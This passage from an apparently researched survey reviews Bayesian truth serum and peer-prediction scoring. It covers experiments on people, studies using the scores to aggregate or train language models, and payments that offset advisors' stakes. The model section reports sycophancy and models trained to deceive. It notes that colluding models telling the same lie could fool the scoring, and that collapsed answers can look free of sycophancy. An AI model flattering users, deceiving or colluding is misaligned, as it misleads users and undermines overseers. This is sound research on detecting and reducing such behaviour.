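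The ranking can also mislead no matter how many questions the client asks. If the rest of the panel relies on a flawed survey, an advisor who distrusts it and correctly rejects a bad plan scores as low as one who is mistaken. The colluders in the earlier example, who secretly agreed to say no without reading the file, would outrank the honest advisors.

Even with a correct ranking, the client doesn't know whose recommendation to follow. In the example with three plans, if A is best, the advisors who choose B rank first because they gave A a probability of 45%. If she followed them, she would adopt plan B. To find that A is best, she would have to combine the probabilities of the whole panel. Prelec and colleagues give a similar case, in which the respondents who would be least surprised by the right answer vote for a different one.

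## Does the truth serum make people more honest in practice?

The theorems assume that respondents know honesty raises their score and act on it. To test whether real people do, researchers need questions on which they can detect a lie. Weaver and Prelec gave people a list of names and technical terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Anyone who claims to recognise an invented item is lying or careless, so the researchers can count these claims. The BTS formula doesn't use information about which items are invented, so it scores the answers as it would if nobody could check them.

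### Invented names

In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses said whether they recognised each of 72 items, 24 of them invented, and estimated how many other people would claim to recognise it. The BTS group read that a scoring method "recently invented by an MIT professor" rewarded honest answers, and that the top third of scorers would receive $25 each. The researchers asked the control group to be honest and paid $25 each to a randomly chosen third of its members. Some people in each group could also earn 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

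The 10 cents led people in the control group to claim to know more items, both real and invented. People in the BTS group claimed fewer invented items than the control group whether or not they could earn the 10 cents, but about as many real ones, so they had not just become reluctant to say yes. They also spent longer on the survey (7 minutes 23 seconds, against 6 minutes 28 seconds). As intended, the scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to know invented items.

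The temptation to lie was weak compared with the prize. Claiming all 24 invented items earned $2.40, while a one-in-three chance of $25 was worth $8.33 on average. In another experiment by Weaver and Prelec, the BTS worked better than having people sign an oath of honesty before the survey.

### Donations and admissions

People also tend to overstate their generosity when it costs them nothing. According to Lehmann, two experiments tested whether the BTS corrects this. Weaver and Prelec asked people what share of their earnings they would donate. Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee, in a study published in 2010, had students vote on whether to donate funds to a public good. In both experiments, some people made real donations and others answered hypothetically, with or without the BTS:

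| Experiment | Real donation | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with BTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee: share voting to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

The BTS removed nearly all of the exaggeration in the first experiment but only about a third of it in the second. Barrage and Lee got the same improvement much more simply, by warning students that people tend to exaggerate in such surveys. In their study, the BTS affected only women and inexperienced respondents.

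The best-known application is a 2012 survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec, who asked over 2,000 psychologists about ten questionable research practices. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay respondents according to their scores and donated to charity on their behalf instead. They told one group that the BTS rewards truthful answers and sent it a link to Prelec's paper. This group admitted to slightly more of the practices than the control group, and the difference was larger for practices that respondents thought harder to defend. In 2014, Loughran and colleagues used a similar method to ask about crimes, and the BTS group reported a greater willingness to offend.

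Nobody knows the true figures in these two studies. The researchers assume that people hide bad behaviour, so that more admissions mean more honesty. This is plausible for research misconduct, but a rise in admissions is weaker evidence than a count of false claims. Lehmann also points out that John and colleagues asked respondents what share of the guilty would admit it. The team evidently expected some people to lie, so it could not rely on the truthful equilibrium.

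### Coins and dice

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues tested much larger groups on Mechanical Turk in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017). They asked people to flip a coin five times in private, report the results and predict how often others would report heads. People earned one cent for each head they reported. The 2,032 people in the control group reported tails 43% of the time, and the 1,822 people in the BTS group did so 47% of the time. If people lied only to earn more, the control group reported about 14% of its tails as heads and the BTS group about 6%.

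The researchers told the BTS group about "an algorithm for detecting truth telling" and promised 50 cents to the top third of scorers. To see whether the extra money explained the result, they also ran a control group with the same expected pay. The higher pay did not make people more honest.

The scoring formula probably doesn't explain the result either. A person learns nothing about other people's coins from her own, so honest people would all predict 50% heads, and under Prelec's theorem they have no reason to report a coin flip honestly. People who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, but because the coins were fair, this reflects how much cheating they expected. The participants also saw no scores while they answered. The most likely explanation is that they believed the announcement.

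In a second experiment, people rolled a die five times and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Frank and colleagues tested two versions of the BTS. About 1,000 people read only the announcement, and about 950 others also saw the current information score of each possible answer. Both groups reported more plausible rolls than the control group. On a standard measure of distance from a fair die, the control group scored 387, the announcement-only group 148 and the group that also saw scores 101. Most of the improvement came from the announcement, and the difference between the two BTS groups was not statistically significant.

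Visible scores had a larger effect in a third experiment, in which workers named their own price, from 10 cents to $1, for completing a quiz. Fewer workers asked for the full dollar under the BTS. With visible scores, a new cluster of workers asked for 80 cents. The researchers believe the scores revealed a group of workers willing to accept that price. But the experiment can't rule out that workers who saw the scores simply picked the answer with the highest score, whether or not it was true.

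### Two registered reports

Two registered reports have tested the BTS, and neither found that it works. In a registered report, researchers submit their hypotheses and methods for review before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a chance result as a finding.

The first followed a study in which Philipp Schoenegger had found that the BTS changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), repeated the study with 706 people in Britain and tried to separate the parts of the treatment:

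| Group | When they made predictions | Bonus | What they read about the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | After all the questions | None | Nothing |
| Extra money | After all the questions | £1 for the top third | The best answers by "quality" would win it |
| Predictions | With each question | None | Nothing |
| BTS | With each question | £1 for the top third | An algorithm would reward truthful answers |

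The BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group's on any of the seven questions, though one question missed the significance threshold of 0.007 by six millionths. The average difference was smaller than in the original study. A few questions showed differences between other pairs of groups, but these disappeared under two alternative statistical tests. Schoenegger and Verheyen count this as a failure to replicate. They don't conclude that the BTS is useless, because their sample was too small to detect very small effects and other questions might give different results.

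The BTS may have had little to correct here, since few people have a reason to lie about whether they believe in determinism. Similarly, Baillon and colleagues found no difference between the BTS and a flat fee in 2022 when they asked about health, well-being and language skills. When they preselected one of the answers, which usually makes people more likely to choose it, the BTS reduced this bias slightly.

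The second registered report asked about views that people might well hide. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." They expected the BTS to increase agreement by making people more willing to admit unpopular opinions. But agreement was lower with the BTS, averaging 23.1 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25.0 with a flat fee, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

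Neville and Williams suggest that people who had read about the algorithm may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the researchers may also have misjudged which answers were socially desirable. For example, the sample was mostly young, so agreeing that younger people are more productive at work may have seemed acceptable. In that case, lower agreement might reflect more careful answers. Without knowing what the participants really thought, we can't tell whether the BTS made them more or less honest.

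In most of the studies with positive results, people had an obvious reason to lie and it was clear which answer was honest. Advisors tempted to flatter a client are more like the people in these studies than those in the philosophy survey. However, advisors often have to work out what they think, while someone who has flipped a coin already knows the result.

### The formula or the announcement?

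Most respondents in these experiments never learned how the scores worked. They read that honest answers would be rewarded, and they answered before seeing any scores. The formula could therefore affect their answers only through what they believed about it. If the researchers had made the same announcement and then picked the winners at random, the answers would have been the same.

Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and compares it to an old technique in psychology, in which researchers tell people that they are connected to a lie detector. His review covers more than 25 mechanisms for eliciting information that nobody can check. He concludes that the announcement is effective, but that most experiments on the BTS provide evidence only about the announcement. (His review, dated May 2025, appeared before Neville and Williams published their results.)

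The announcement may also be untrue, since no client can promise that the other advisors are honest and that Prelec's assumptions hold. If advisors find this out, they may stop believing her. Lehmann thinks that a survey of energy experts by Zhou and colleagues shows the assumptions failing. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% or by 51% or more received high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% received negative scores. This looks absurd, but it doesn't prove that the assumptions failed, because the BTS treats the possible answers as separate categories and the theorem doesn't require neighbouring answers to have similar scores.

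Researchers can separate the effect of the formula from that of the announcement by paying people by the BTS without telling them that honesty pays. Weaver and Prelec did this in their third experiment, in which people received no explanation but saw their scores change as they answered. They claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the scores. This is the best evidence that the formula itself has an effect, but it comes from only 27 people, according to Schoenegger and Verheyen. The learning also required a long series of questions with immediate feedback, so an advisor who answers one question about one plan could not learn this way.

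Schoenegger and Verheyen paid the group that received extra money by the same information scores as the BTS group, but told its members only that the bonus depended on the quality of their answers. The two groups' answers differed on two of the seven questions in the main analysis. Since nobody knows which answers were honest, this shows at most that the wording affects what people say.

Explaining the formula might not solve the problem, because few people would follow the logarithms and geometric means. Even a simpler rule can confuse people. The paper *Belief Elicitation* tested the binarized scoring rule, which pays for forecasts in chances of winning a prize, on participants who had full information about their incentives. They were told the correct probability and only had to report it, but more than 40% of their reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants reported the truth every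 time. Understanding the payments can also do harm. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, players used what they knew to coordinate on uninformative answers.

### Lehmann's verdict and the case for the BTS

Lehmann finds limited and generally weak evidence that these mechanisms affect truth-telling, and he doesn't yet recommend using any of them in science, policy or business. He blames the mechanisms' complexity, because researchers can't properly test a mechanism they can't explain to respondents. Many studies also used respondents who knew little about the subject. He notes at least six times that participants did barely better than random guessing, so better incentives could hardly have improved their answers.

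He argues that researchers should compare these mechanisms with simply asking people and paying them a flat fee, which often works well. A complicated payment may distract people or make them less willing to answer carefully for its own sake. This is the relevant comparison for a client because she would otherwise pay a flat fee.

Prelec suggested in 2004 that researchers needn't explain the BTS formula and could just assure respondents that honesty pays. Researchers do the same with proper scoring rules, which most forecasters couldn't write down either. Lehmann replies that under a proper scoring rule the assurance is true whatever other people do, at least for a forecaster who cares only about her average payment.

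A better reply is that the BTS, unlike a fake lie detector, can make the promise that honesty pays roughly true. In Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who claimed to recognise invented items lost points. This matters to a client who consults the same advisors repeatedly, because the advisors will eventually notice whether honesty pays. Frank and colleagues concede that their announcement may have worked no better than "the threat of an angry god", but they think the visible scores added something. Their dice experiment gives this only weak support.

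Some experiments on other mechanisms do support paying people by comparing them with others. Slides on *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* describe one in which workers rated content under one of 14 schemes, including warnings that someone would review their answers, payments for accuracy or agreement, and the BTS. Lehmann reports that announcing the BTS produced more accurate ratings than a proper scoring rule. This result is again about the announcement, and it would be odd if a promise about an unexplained formula gave better incentives than payment for being right.

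Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested peer betting, a different payment method closely related to Bayesian markets. They explained the rewards completely and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. Participants had to guess which of two boxes of marbles the researchers had chosen. They could draw a marble from that box as a clue if they first did an extra unpaid task. People who bet on other participants' answers did more of these tasks than people paid a flat fee, and people who bet on the true answer did the most. Those who did more tasks also guessed more accurately.

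According to Lehmann, this is stronger evidence for an incentive than most BTS experiments provide, and it concerns effort as well as honesty. The same researchers found that peer betting increased admissions of breaking safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%, but it made people feel they understood the survey less well. In a separate study, a Bayesian market, which is very similar to peer betting, had no effect on truthfulness.

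### Practical costs

Answering a BTS survey takes a lot of work. For a question with seven possible answers, a respondent must predict what percentage of people will choose each one. Schoenegger and Verheyen's participants did this for seven questions, so they entered 49 numbers in addition to their seven answers. Weaver and Prelec kept the task manageable by asking only whether people recognised an item and letting them predict the share who would say yes in steps of ten percentage points. A client can also simplify the task by asking yes-or-no questions, although she then learns less from each answer.

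Thinking about other people's answers may also change one's own. In the registered report, people who made a prediction with each question but received no bonus answered differently from the flat-fee group on one question out of seven. This evidence is weak, but a client can avoid the problem by asking for all the answers before any predictions.

Schoenegger and Verheyen required every prediction to be at least 1%, which rules out the infinite penalty for a prediction of 0%. If someone predicts 1% for an answer that 40% of people choose, that answer contributes 0.4 × ln(0.01/0.4) = −1.48 points to their prediction score, a large but finite penalty. But when there are seven options, a respondent who is sure that everyone will give the same answer can't predict more than 94% for it.

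Most experiments also avoided making large payments or leaving respondents in debt by giving a fixed bonus to the top third or half instead of paying for each point. Lehmann objects that such a prize distorts the incentives. To see how, suppose the client in the running example ranks a large, honest panel by information score on a single question, gives the top third a bonus, and breaks ties at random. An advisor with favourable evidence says yes. She can win only if the plan is good, which has a probability of 8/13, and she then shares first place with 80% of the panel. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 8/13 × (1/3)/0.8, or 26%.

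If she lies and says no, she can win only if the plan is bad, which has a probability of 5/13. But she would then share first place with only 50% of the panel, so her overall chance is 5/13 × (1/3)/0.5, which is also 26%. Telling the truth has lost its 0.21-point advantage over lying. Adding up scores over many questions, as the experiments did, probably reduces the distortion, but a client with one question should pay by the point and cover possible losses with a flat fee.

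Respondents must also wait for their money, because nobody can calculate the final scores until everyone has answered. In their first experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed people a score immediately by comparing their answers with those from earlier sessions. Neville and Williams thought participants might doubt that the bonus would arrive, so they split the survey in two and paid one BTS group a first bonus of 50 pence after the first half. Processing that bonus took about 48 hours. The early payment made no significant difference to the answers and may have confused people. Only 76% of that group could later say what share of participants would get a bonus, compared with 96% of the group that received everything at the end.

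A simpler meta-question may avoid some of these drawbacks. In 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to make ten forecasts. They told one group that it would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Lehmann reports that this group was significantly more accurate than people paid a flat fee and about as accurate as people paid according to the actual outcomes. Participants didn't need a formula to see why they should look for the right answer, since they could expect superforecasters to find it too. Lehmann warns that experts might withhold private information under this scheme if they doubt that the superforecasters have it.

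## Does the method work when the advisors are language models?

In the experiments on people, respondents read that honesty would pay, and many seem to have believed it. A client who asks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can't rely on that incentive. A model has no use for $20, and a score the client calculates afterwards can't change an answer already given. The score can influence a model only if a developer trains the model on it, adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

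The assumption that advisors share a prior is also easier to satisfy with language models. These models choose their words partly at random, so a client can ask one model the same question many times and get different answers. Mytsyk and colleagues treat such a set of responses as a panel. The responses all come from the same program with the same instructions, so they can be assumed to share a prior, and their signals are independent draws from the distribution of answers the model tends to give. That distribution is the "state" in Prelec's theorem. An honest panel therefore shows the client what the model tends to answer, and adding more responses won't help if the model is wrong about the plan.

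### Shared mistakes

Using a panel of different models doesn't fully avoid this problem, because different models make many of the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives several reasons why. Developers train their models on much of the same text and build them in similar ways, and users often give them the same prompts.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, show that shared knowledge can't be the only cause of agreement between models. They gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was correct, yet the correlation between some pairs of models' answers was as high as 0.35. In another test, when several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

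The client can estimate how much information a panel's votes carry. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 among ten language models, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of more accurate models were not more independent. Among the most capable models tested, the correlation was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Panels that mixed these models with openly available ones gave the most accurate majority votes.

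*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes panels that predicted the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of something to different customers. Sixteen votes were worth about two independent ones. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real outcomes.

Some of this agreement could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) accounts for this by estimating how often each judge makes each kind of error at a given level of difficulty, then simulating panels whose members make those errors independently. If the real panel's majority is less accurate than the simulated majorities, the judges share mistakes that difficulty doesn't explain.

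Shared training data affects the client's panel much as the flawed market survey did. It doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to be honest under the BTS, but it can make the surprisingly popular answer wrong.

### Choosing among the models' answers

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) tested whether BTS scores help a client choose the right answer. Four language models judged 871 code-review items, and the study compared majority vote with several versions of BTS and with the surprisingly popular rule. Every alternative was less accurate than majority vote, by about one percentage point. A smaller test with 150 questions from three standard benchmarks showed the same pattern.

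The gap was statistically significant, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.031. Liu used a test that depends only on the items that one method got right and the other got wrong. The exact form of the test gives these p-values for six, eight or nine such items, all in favour of majority vote, so the methods probably differed in accuracy on fewer than ten of the 871 items. With only four voters, there were few opportunities to overturn a majority.

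The BTS variants did better than majority vote on *calibration*, which measures whether stated confidence matches accuracy. If a method assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, about 80 should be right. The variants reduced the average calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu explains that the scores shrink extreme confidence, which improves calibration but lowers accuracy somewhat, and suggests using majority vote to pick the answer and BTS to estimate confidence in it.

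Liu's study tests the formula as a way to aggregate models' answers. The models were not trained on the scores, so the scores gave them no incentive to answer differently. Based on the result, the client should not expect better decisions from applying the formula to models' answers. The study did not test whether training a model on the formula would make it more honest.

Nobody appears to have replicated Liu's study directly, but two other groups have tested the surprisingly popular rule on language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) calculate what each model should predict about the others' answers from how often the models agree across many questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. They prove that, under their assumptions, the right answer's average lead is at least as large under majority vote as under the surprisingly popular rule.

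A smaller lead need not change the decision. Suppose every model is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, so that two models agree on 68% of questions. If 60% of the panel says yes, the average calculated prediction for "yes" is 53.6%. "Yes" beats its prediction by 6.4 points and an even split by 10 points, so both rules choose it. The two rules always agree in this case. They can differ only if the models differ in accuracy or the two answers are not alike, as with Philadelphia and Columbia. Ai and colleagues remove the difference between the answers by shuffling their labels at random. They also propose an "inverse" version of the rule, which did better than majority vote in their experiments.

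Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took 25 answers from each of five models and also asked what percentage of language models would say yes. The questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and events that happened after the models' training. Neither the surprisingly popular rule nor any other method they tested for combining answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer, and none of the methods did better than chance on the events after training.

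The models predicted each other's answers well, but the panels lacked a minority that knew the right answer and expected the others to miss it. According to the main text, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time on 35 very difficult questions. According to an appendix, choosing the surprisingly popular answer itself brought large gains, but the results for individual models don't show them. That rule was right on 8% to 29% of these questions, about the same as majority vote.

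### Training a model on the score

Mytsyk and colleagues used the BTS to reduce *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. A sycophantic model changes its answer to match that opinion.

During training, a small model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) produced 64 responses to each question, each containing an answer and a prediction. Each response's reward was its BTS score at α = 1, calculated from the 64 responses. The training method then made responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Training never used the correct answers. The prompt asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", but the reward depended on the model's other responses, so the researchers were relying on that percentage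 being similar for people and for the model.

The running example shows why this might discourage flattery. Suppose the user likes the plan, each response has a 30% chance of saying yes regardless of its signal, and all the predictions allow for this. On a large panel, the expected information score of a response with an unfavourable signal is +0.086 if it says no and −0.063 if it flatters the user. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honesty scores higher than flattery, averaged over questions, for any rate of flattery between 0 and 100%, but they don't prove that training will therefore reduce sycophancy.

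The argument depends on accurate predictions. Suppose 25% of responses say "true" without the user's opinion and 50% say it with the opinion, but the responses still predict 25%. "True" is then more common than predicted and scores +0.69, while "false" scores −0.41, so training increases sycophancy. The prediction score corrects this by rewarding responses that predict the actual 50%. In four of the five training runs that used parts of the BTS score, sycophancy rose at first and then usually fell, which is consistent with this explanation. Each version was run only once, however, so the rise could be chance.

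The researchers measured sycophancy by asking 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changed. Before training, it changed on 23% of them. They compared the BTS with four methods that train on the correct answers:

| Training method | Answers that changed, after training | Change in accuracy with the user's opinion | Change in accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
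| BTS score | 4% | +13 points | −2 points |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 points | 0 |
| Examples with made-up user opinions | 1% | +22 points | +1 point |
| Adjusting only the parts linked to sycophancy | 3% | +19 points | +2 points |
| SMART, which trains on searched lines of reasoning | 17% | 0 | −1 point |

Bayesian truth serum did about as well as most of the methods that need correct answers, but it used roughly eighty times as much computation as two of the comparison methods that rely on ready-made examples.

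### When every answer becomes the same

Mytsyk and colleagues also trained a model on the information score alone. It ended up choosing the same option every time, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. With the prompt used in training, such a model looks free of sycophancy because it never changes its answer to please the user.

Training can't undo the collapse. Under the formula, if all 64 responses give the same answer, they all get the same information score, whatever they predicted. None is above average, so the training method has nothing to reinforce. The full BTS score still varies with their predictions, but once these are identical too, every reward is zero.

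The full score didn't always prevent this. When the researchers trained another model, Phi-3, its answers also collapsed, and they had to use the correct answers to pick an earlier version by hand. A client who didn't have the correct answers couldn't do that. The other three models showed no significant improvement on the true-or-false questions. All five models held their positions longer when the user kept objecting, and the gain was significant for three.

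It is also unclear which part of BTS produced the improvement. Training on the prediction score alone reduced the share of changed answers by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full score, even though the prediction score doesn't depend on the response's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but one of their guesses is that the prompt had an effect because it stated that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward.

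The methods with the best guarantees did not work best either. The robust truth serum makes honesty an equilibrium even on small panels, but training on it raised the share of changed answers by 11 points. The peer truth serum, which has weaker guarantees, lowered it by 15 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that countering flattery requires a higher reward for rare answers. They also note that the robust version scores each response against only two others, so its rewards may have been too noisy.

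### Using one answer to predict another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction without a meta-question. A separate language model, called the expert, makes the forecasts that the client would otherwise calculate from the prior:

1. Two models, the source and the target, answer the same question.
2. The expert calculates how probable the target's answer is before seeing the source's answer.
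3. It calculates the probability again after seeing the source's answer.
4. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

So the source scores well if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. Every participant takes each role in turn. If the expert knew the prior, the source would have the same incentive to be honest as in ordinary peer prediction, because the first probability doesn't depend on the source's answer.

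To test the method, Qiu and colleagues used 50,000 false answers to train a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive. They then generated answers with four copies of a model, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This training restored most of the accuracy the deceptive model had lost. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but its scores worked better than a 7-billion-parameter model's direct judgements of quality.

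They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest from deceptive answers without training. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, direct judgements did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. The difference is plausible because a judge has to decide whether a persuasive answer is true, while the expert only has to assess whether one answer makes another more likely.

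The guarantee again depends on other participants being honest. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the participants and experts share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their priors differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts drawn from the same population. The paper claims that the experts needn't be honest to begin with, because they are rewarded for accurate probabilities, but its description of the procedure assumes that they are honest. The theorems don't cover collusion, and three of the four copies in the training experiment had no instructions to deceive. Models that all told the same lie would also make each other's answers easier to predict.

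### Honesty and accuracy

The three studies use their scores for different purposes:

| Study | What the score determines | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | Which answer to accept | About one point less accurate than majority vote |
| Mytsyk and colleagues | Which responses training makes more likely | Answers changed to suit the user fell from 23% to 4% in the main model |
| Qiu and colleagues | Which answers training makes more likely, and how models rank | Most of the accuracy lost to deception training returned |

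Accuracy rose in both training studies, but probably because the models stopped giving worse answers than they could produce. In the study by Mytsyk and colleagues, accuracy rose by 13 points when the user gave an opinion and fell by 2 points when the user didn't. Qiu and colleagues found that their training had little effect on models that hadn't first been trained to deceive. Liu's models had no apparent reason to answer dishonestly, so there was little dishonesty for a score to correct. Mytsyk and colleagues state that their reward would preserve an error if the model's belief were wrong.

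A more recent proposal, *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026), has the same limit. It scores a model by comparing its own repeated answers, so the client needs no other advisors. She asks about one plan twice, and if the two answers differ, the model loses a point. If they match, she asks about other plans chosen at random until the same answer appears again. The model then earns points equal to the number of extra plans she asked about, minus one.

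A model that always says yes earns nothing, because the first extra plan produces a match. If half of all plans are good and the model always identifies them correctly, a match takes two extra plans on average, and the model earns one point. A model that judges every plan wrongly also earns one point.

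## What if an advisor cares about the decision?

Prelec's theorem assumes that advisors want only a high score. Suppose a supplier has promised one advisor a $10,000 commission if the client adopts the plan. She reads the file and finds unfavourable evidence. An honest "no" would give her a better score on average, but a "yes" makes the commission more likely. Honesty pays her more if

payment per point × truth margin > stake × influence

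Her stake is how much money the decision is worth to her. Her influence is how much the probability of adoption rises if she says yes instead of no. If her commission is $10,000 and her influence is 5 percentage points, lying is worth 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 to her. On a large panel her truth margin is 0.20 points, so the client must pay about $2,500 per point to offset that. At $100 per point, she would be honest only if the commission were below $400.

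Raising the rate is expensive. If the client follows the majority, an advisor with unfavourable evidence has 5 points of influence on a panel of about 130. At $2,500 per point, an honest advisor can lose about $1,500, so the client would have to pay each advisor a flat fee of that size to ensure that no honest advisor owed her money. She would pay about $200,000 in fees to protect the decision from a $10,000 commission. If she knows which advisor has the commission, she would do better to leave that advisor out.

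Other methods have smaller truth margins, so they need higher rates. The robust truth serum has a margin of 0.08 for this advisor, so the client would have to pay $6,250 per point. An honest advisor would then earn about $9,000 on average, nearly as much as the commission. Peer prediction would need about $23,000 per point.

The condition is only an approximation, especially on a small panel, where each advisor has more influence. On a panel of eleven that decides by majority vote, her vote decides the outcome when the other ten split evenly. Given her unfavourable evidence, the probability of this is 18%, so the temptation is about $1,800 instead of $500. The truth margin also changes, and under Prelec's formula for finite groups it is so small on a panel of eight that a rival supplier could cheaply buy a "no" from an advisor with favourable evidence.

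The calculation also assumes that the other advisors are honest. If they flatter at the 30% rate from the earlier sycophancy example, the truth margin for an honest "no" falls to 0.15, and the client must pay about $3,400 per point.

### Deducting the stake

A client who knows an advisor's stake can cancel it. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a company's chief strategy officer who asks a division head how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high. The officer will develop the product if the probability is above some threshold. Development would increase the division head's influence in the company, so she has a reason to exaggerate. Boutilier proposes to pay her

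proper score − value to her of the decision taken

If the company develops the product, she gets the benefit, but her pay falls by the same amount. Her total then depends only on her score, and she does best by reporting her true forecast. Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

She may still refuse to take part. If development is worth $10,000 to her, she might prefer to give no forecast and hope that the company develops the product anyway. To rule this out, the officer can pay her $10,000 if he rejects the product and nothing if he develops it. This makes her indifferent between the two decisions, and he can add a score to reward accuracy. The compensation can be as large as her whole stake. Boutilier recommends consulting experts who have only a small stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the client's, which he thinks is usually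 true of outside consultants.

The officer doesn't have to reveal his threshold in advance. He can announce the scoring rule and promise to deduct the value of whatever decision he takes. Keeping the threshold secret without deducting anything would make lying harder to plan, but wouldn't remove the incentive to lie.

Boutilier assumes that the client will observe demand and can score the forecast against it. But if an advisor's stake depends only on the decision, the client can calculate the deduction without observing any outcome. In principle, she could subtract it from a BTS score, which would restore the assumption that advisors care only about their scores. Boutilier doesn't analyse this combination.

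The deduction must also be accurate. Suppose the client knows what each decision is worth to the advisor only to within $2,000. She might overestimate one value by $2,000 and underestimate the other by the same amount, and the advisor could then gain up to $4,000 by lying. If the client always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint, the advisor can gain at most $2,000.

Even this can be expensive to overcome. Under the quadratic rule, a forecast that is wrong by 10 percentage points loses 0.01 points on average. To ensure that a $2,000 temptation moves the forecast no further than that, the client would have to pay $200,000 per point. Boutilier points out that she doesn't need such strong incentives at every probability. A false forecast harms her only if it changes her decision, so she can use a rule that penalizes errors most heavily near her threshold. A forecast that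 barely crosses the threshold also does little harm, because she is almost indifferent between the decisions at that point.

### How much manipulation can a budget prevent?

A client often suspects that her advisors have a stake in her decision but doesn't know what it is. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies how far she can limit the influence of those stakes. In the paper's example, a city asks experts for the probability of a hurricane or similar event within five years, and spends on flood barriers in proportion to the average forecast. An expert with ties to a construction company gains from every dollar the city spends, while one who owns property near the barriers may lose.

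Suppose the city spends $100,000 for each percentage point of the average forecast, up to $10 million. It consults ten experts, each of whom gains a tenth of a cent for every dollar spent. The city has $100,000 to reward accuracy, so it pays each expert up to $10,000 under the quadratic rule. An expert who exaggerates by 5 percentage points raises the average forecast by half a point and spending by $50,000. She gains $50 from the extra spending and loses $25 in expected accuracy payments. An exaggeration of this size maximizes her net gain, and if all ten experts do the same, the city overspends by $500,000.

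In an earlier version of the paper, Wüthrich and colleagues explain why the experts have an incentive to lie a little. The gain from a lie grows in proportion to its size, while the loss under a proper scoring rule is close to zero for very small lies. Doubling the city's budget would halve the exaggeration to 2.5 points, but no finite budget would eliminate it.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. For any payment rule and any way of turning reports into spending, there are beliefs the experts might hold for which the error in spending is at least about

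(total stake / budget) × (slope² / number of experts)

where the total stake is what all the experts together gain or lose per dollar spent, and the slope is how much spending rises as the average forecast goes from 0 to 100%. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Their *adaptive-payment mechanism* comes close to this limit for a class of decision rules made up of straight-line segments. It concentrates the payments where spending responds most strongly to the forecasts, much as Boutilier suggests for forecasts near a threshold.

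The city can therefore reduce manipulation by raising its budget, responding less strongly to the forecasts or consulting more experts. Consulting more experts helps only if the new ones have no stake in the decision. If each of them also gains a tenth of a cent per dollar, the total stake grows as fast as the number of experts and the error stays the same. With a fixed budget, adding experts also gives each one less reason to work on her forecast.

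Bribes are easier to prevent than personal interests, because the briber has to find them worthwhile. Suppose the ten experts have no stake in the decision, but a construction company offers each of them a tenth of a cent per dollar the city spends. If the city would otherwise spend $3 million, the bribes raise this to $3.5 million and cost the company $35,000. The company loses money unless it earns more than 7 cents on each extra dollar the city spends. Smaller bribes cost slightly less per extra dollar, but no bribe is worthwhile if the company earns less than 6 cents on each. Doubling the city's budget for accuracy would raise the 6-cent threshold to 12 cents.

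Wüthrich and colleagues prove that a large enough budget can prevent all bribes in this way. In their model a bribe is proportional to total spending, so the company also pays for barriers that the city would have built anyway. Bribery would be cheaper if the company could pay only for the increase in spending, but it would have to know how much the city would have spent without the bribe.

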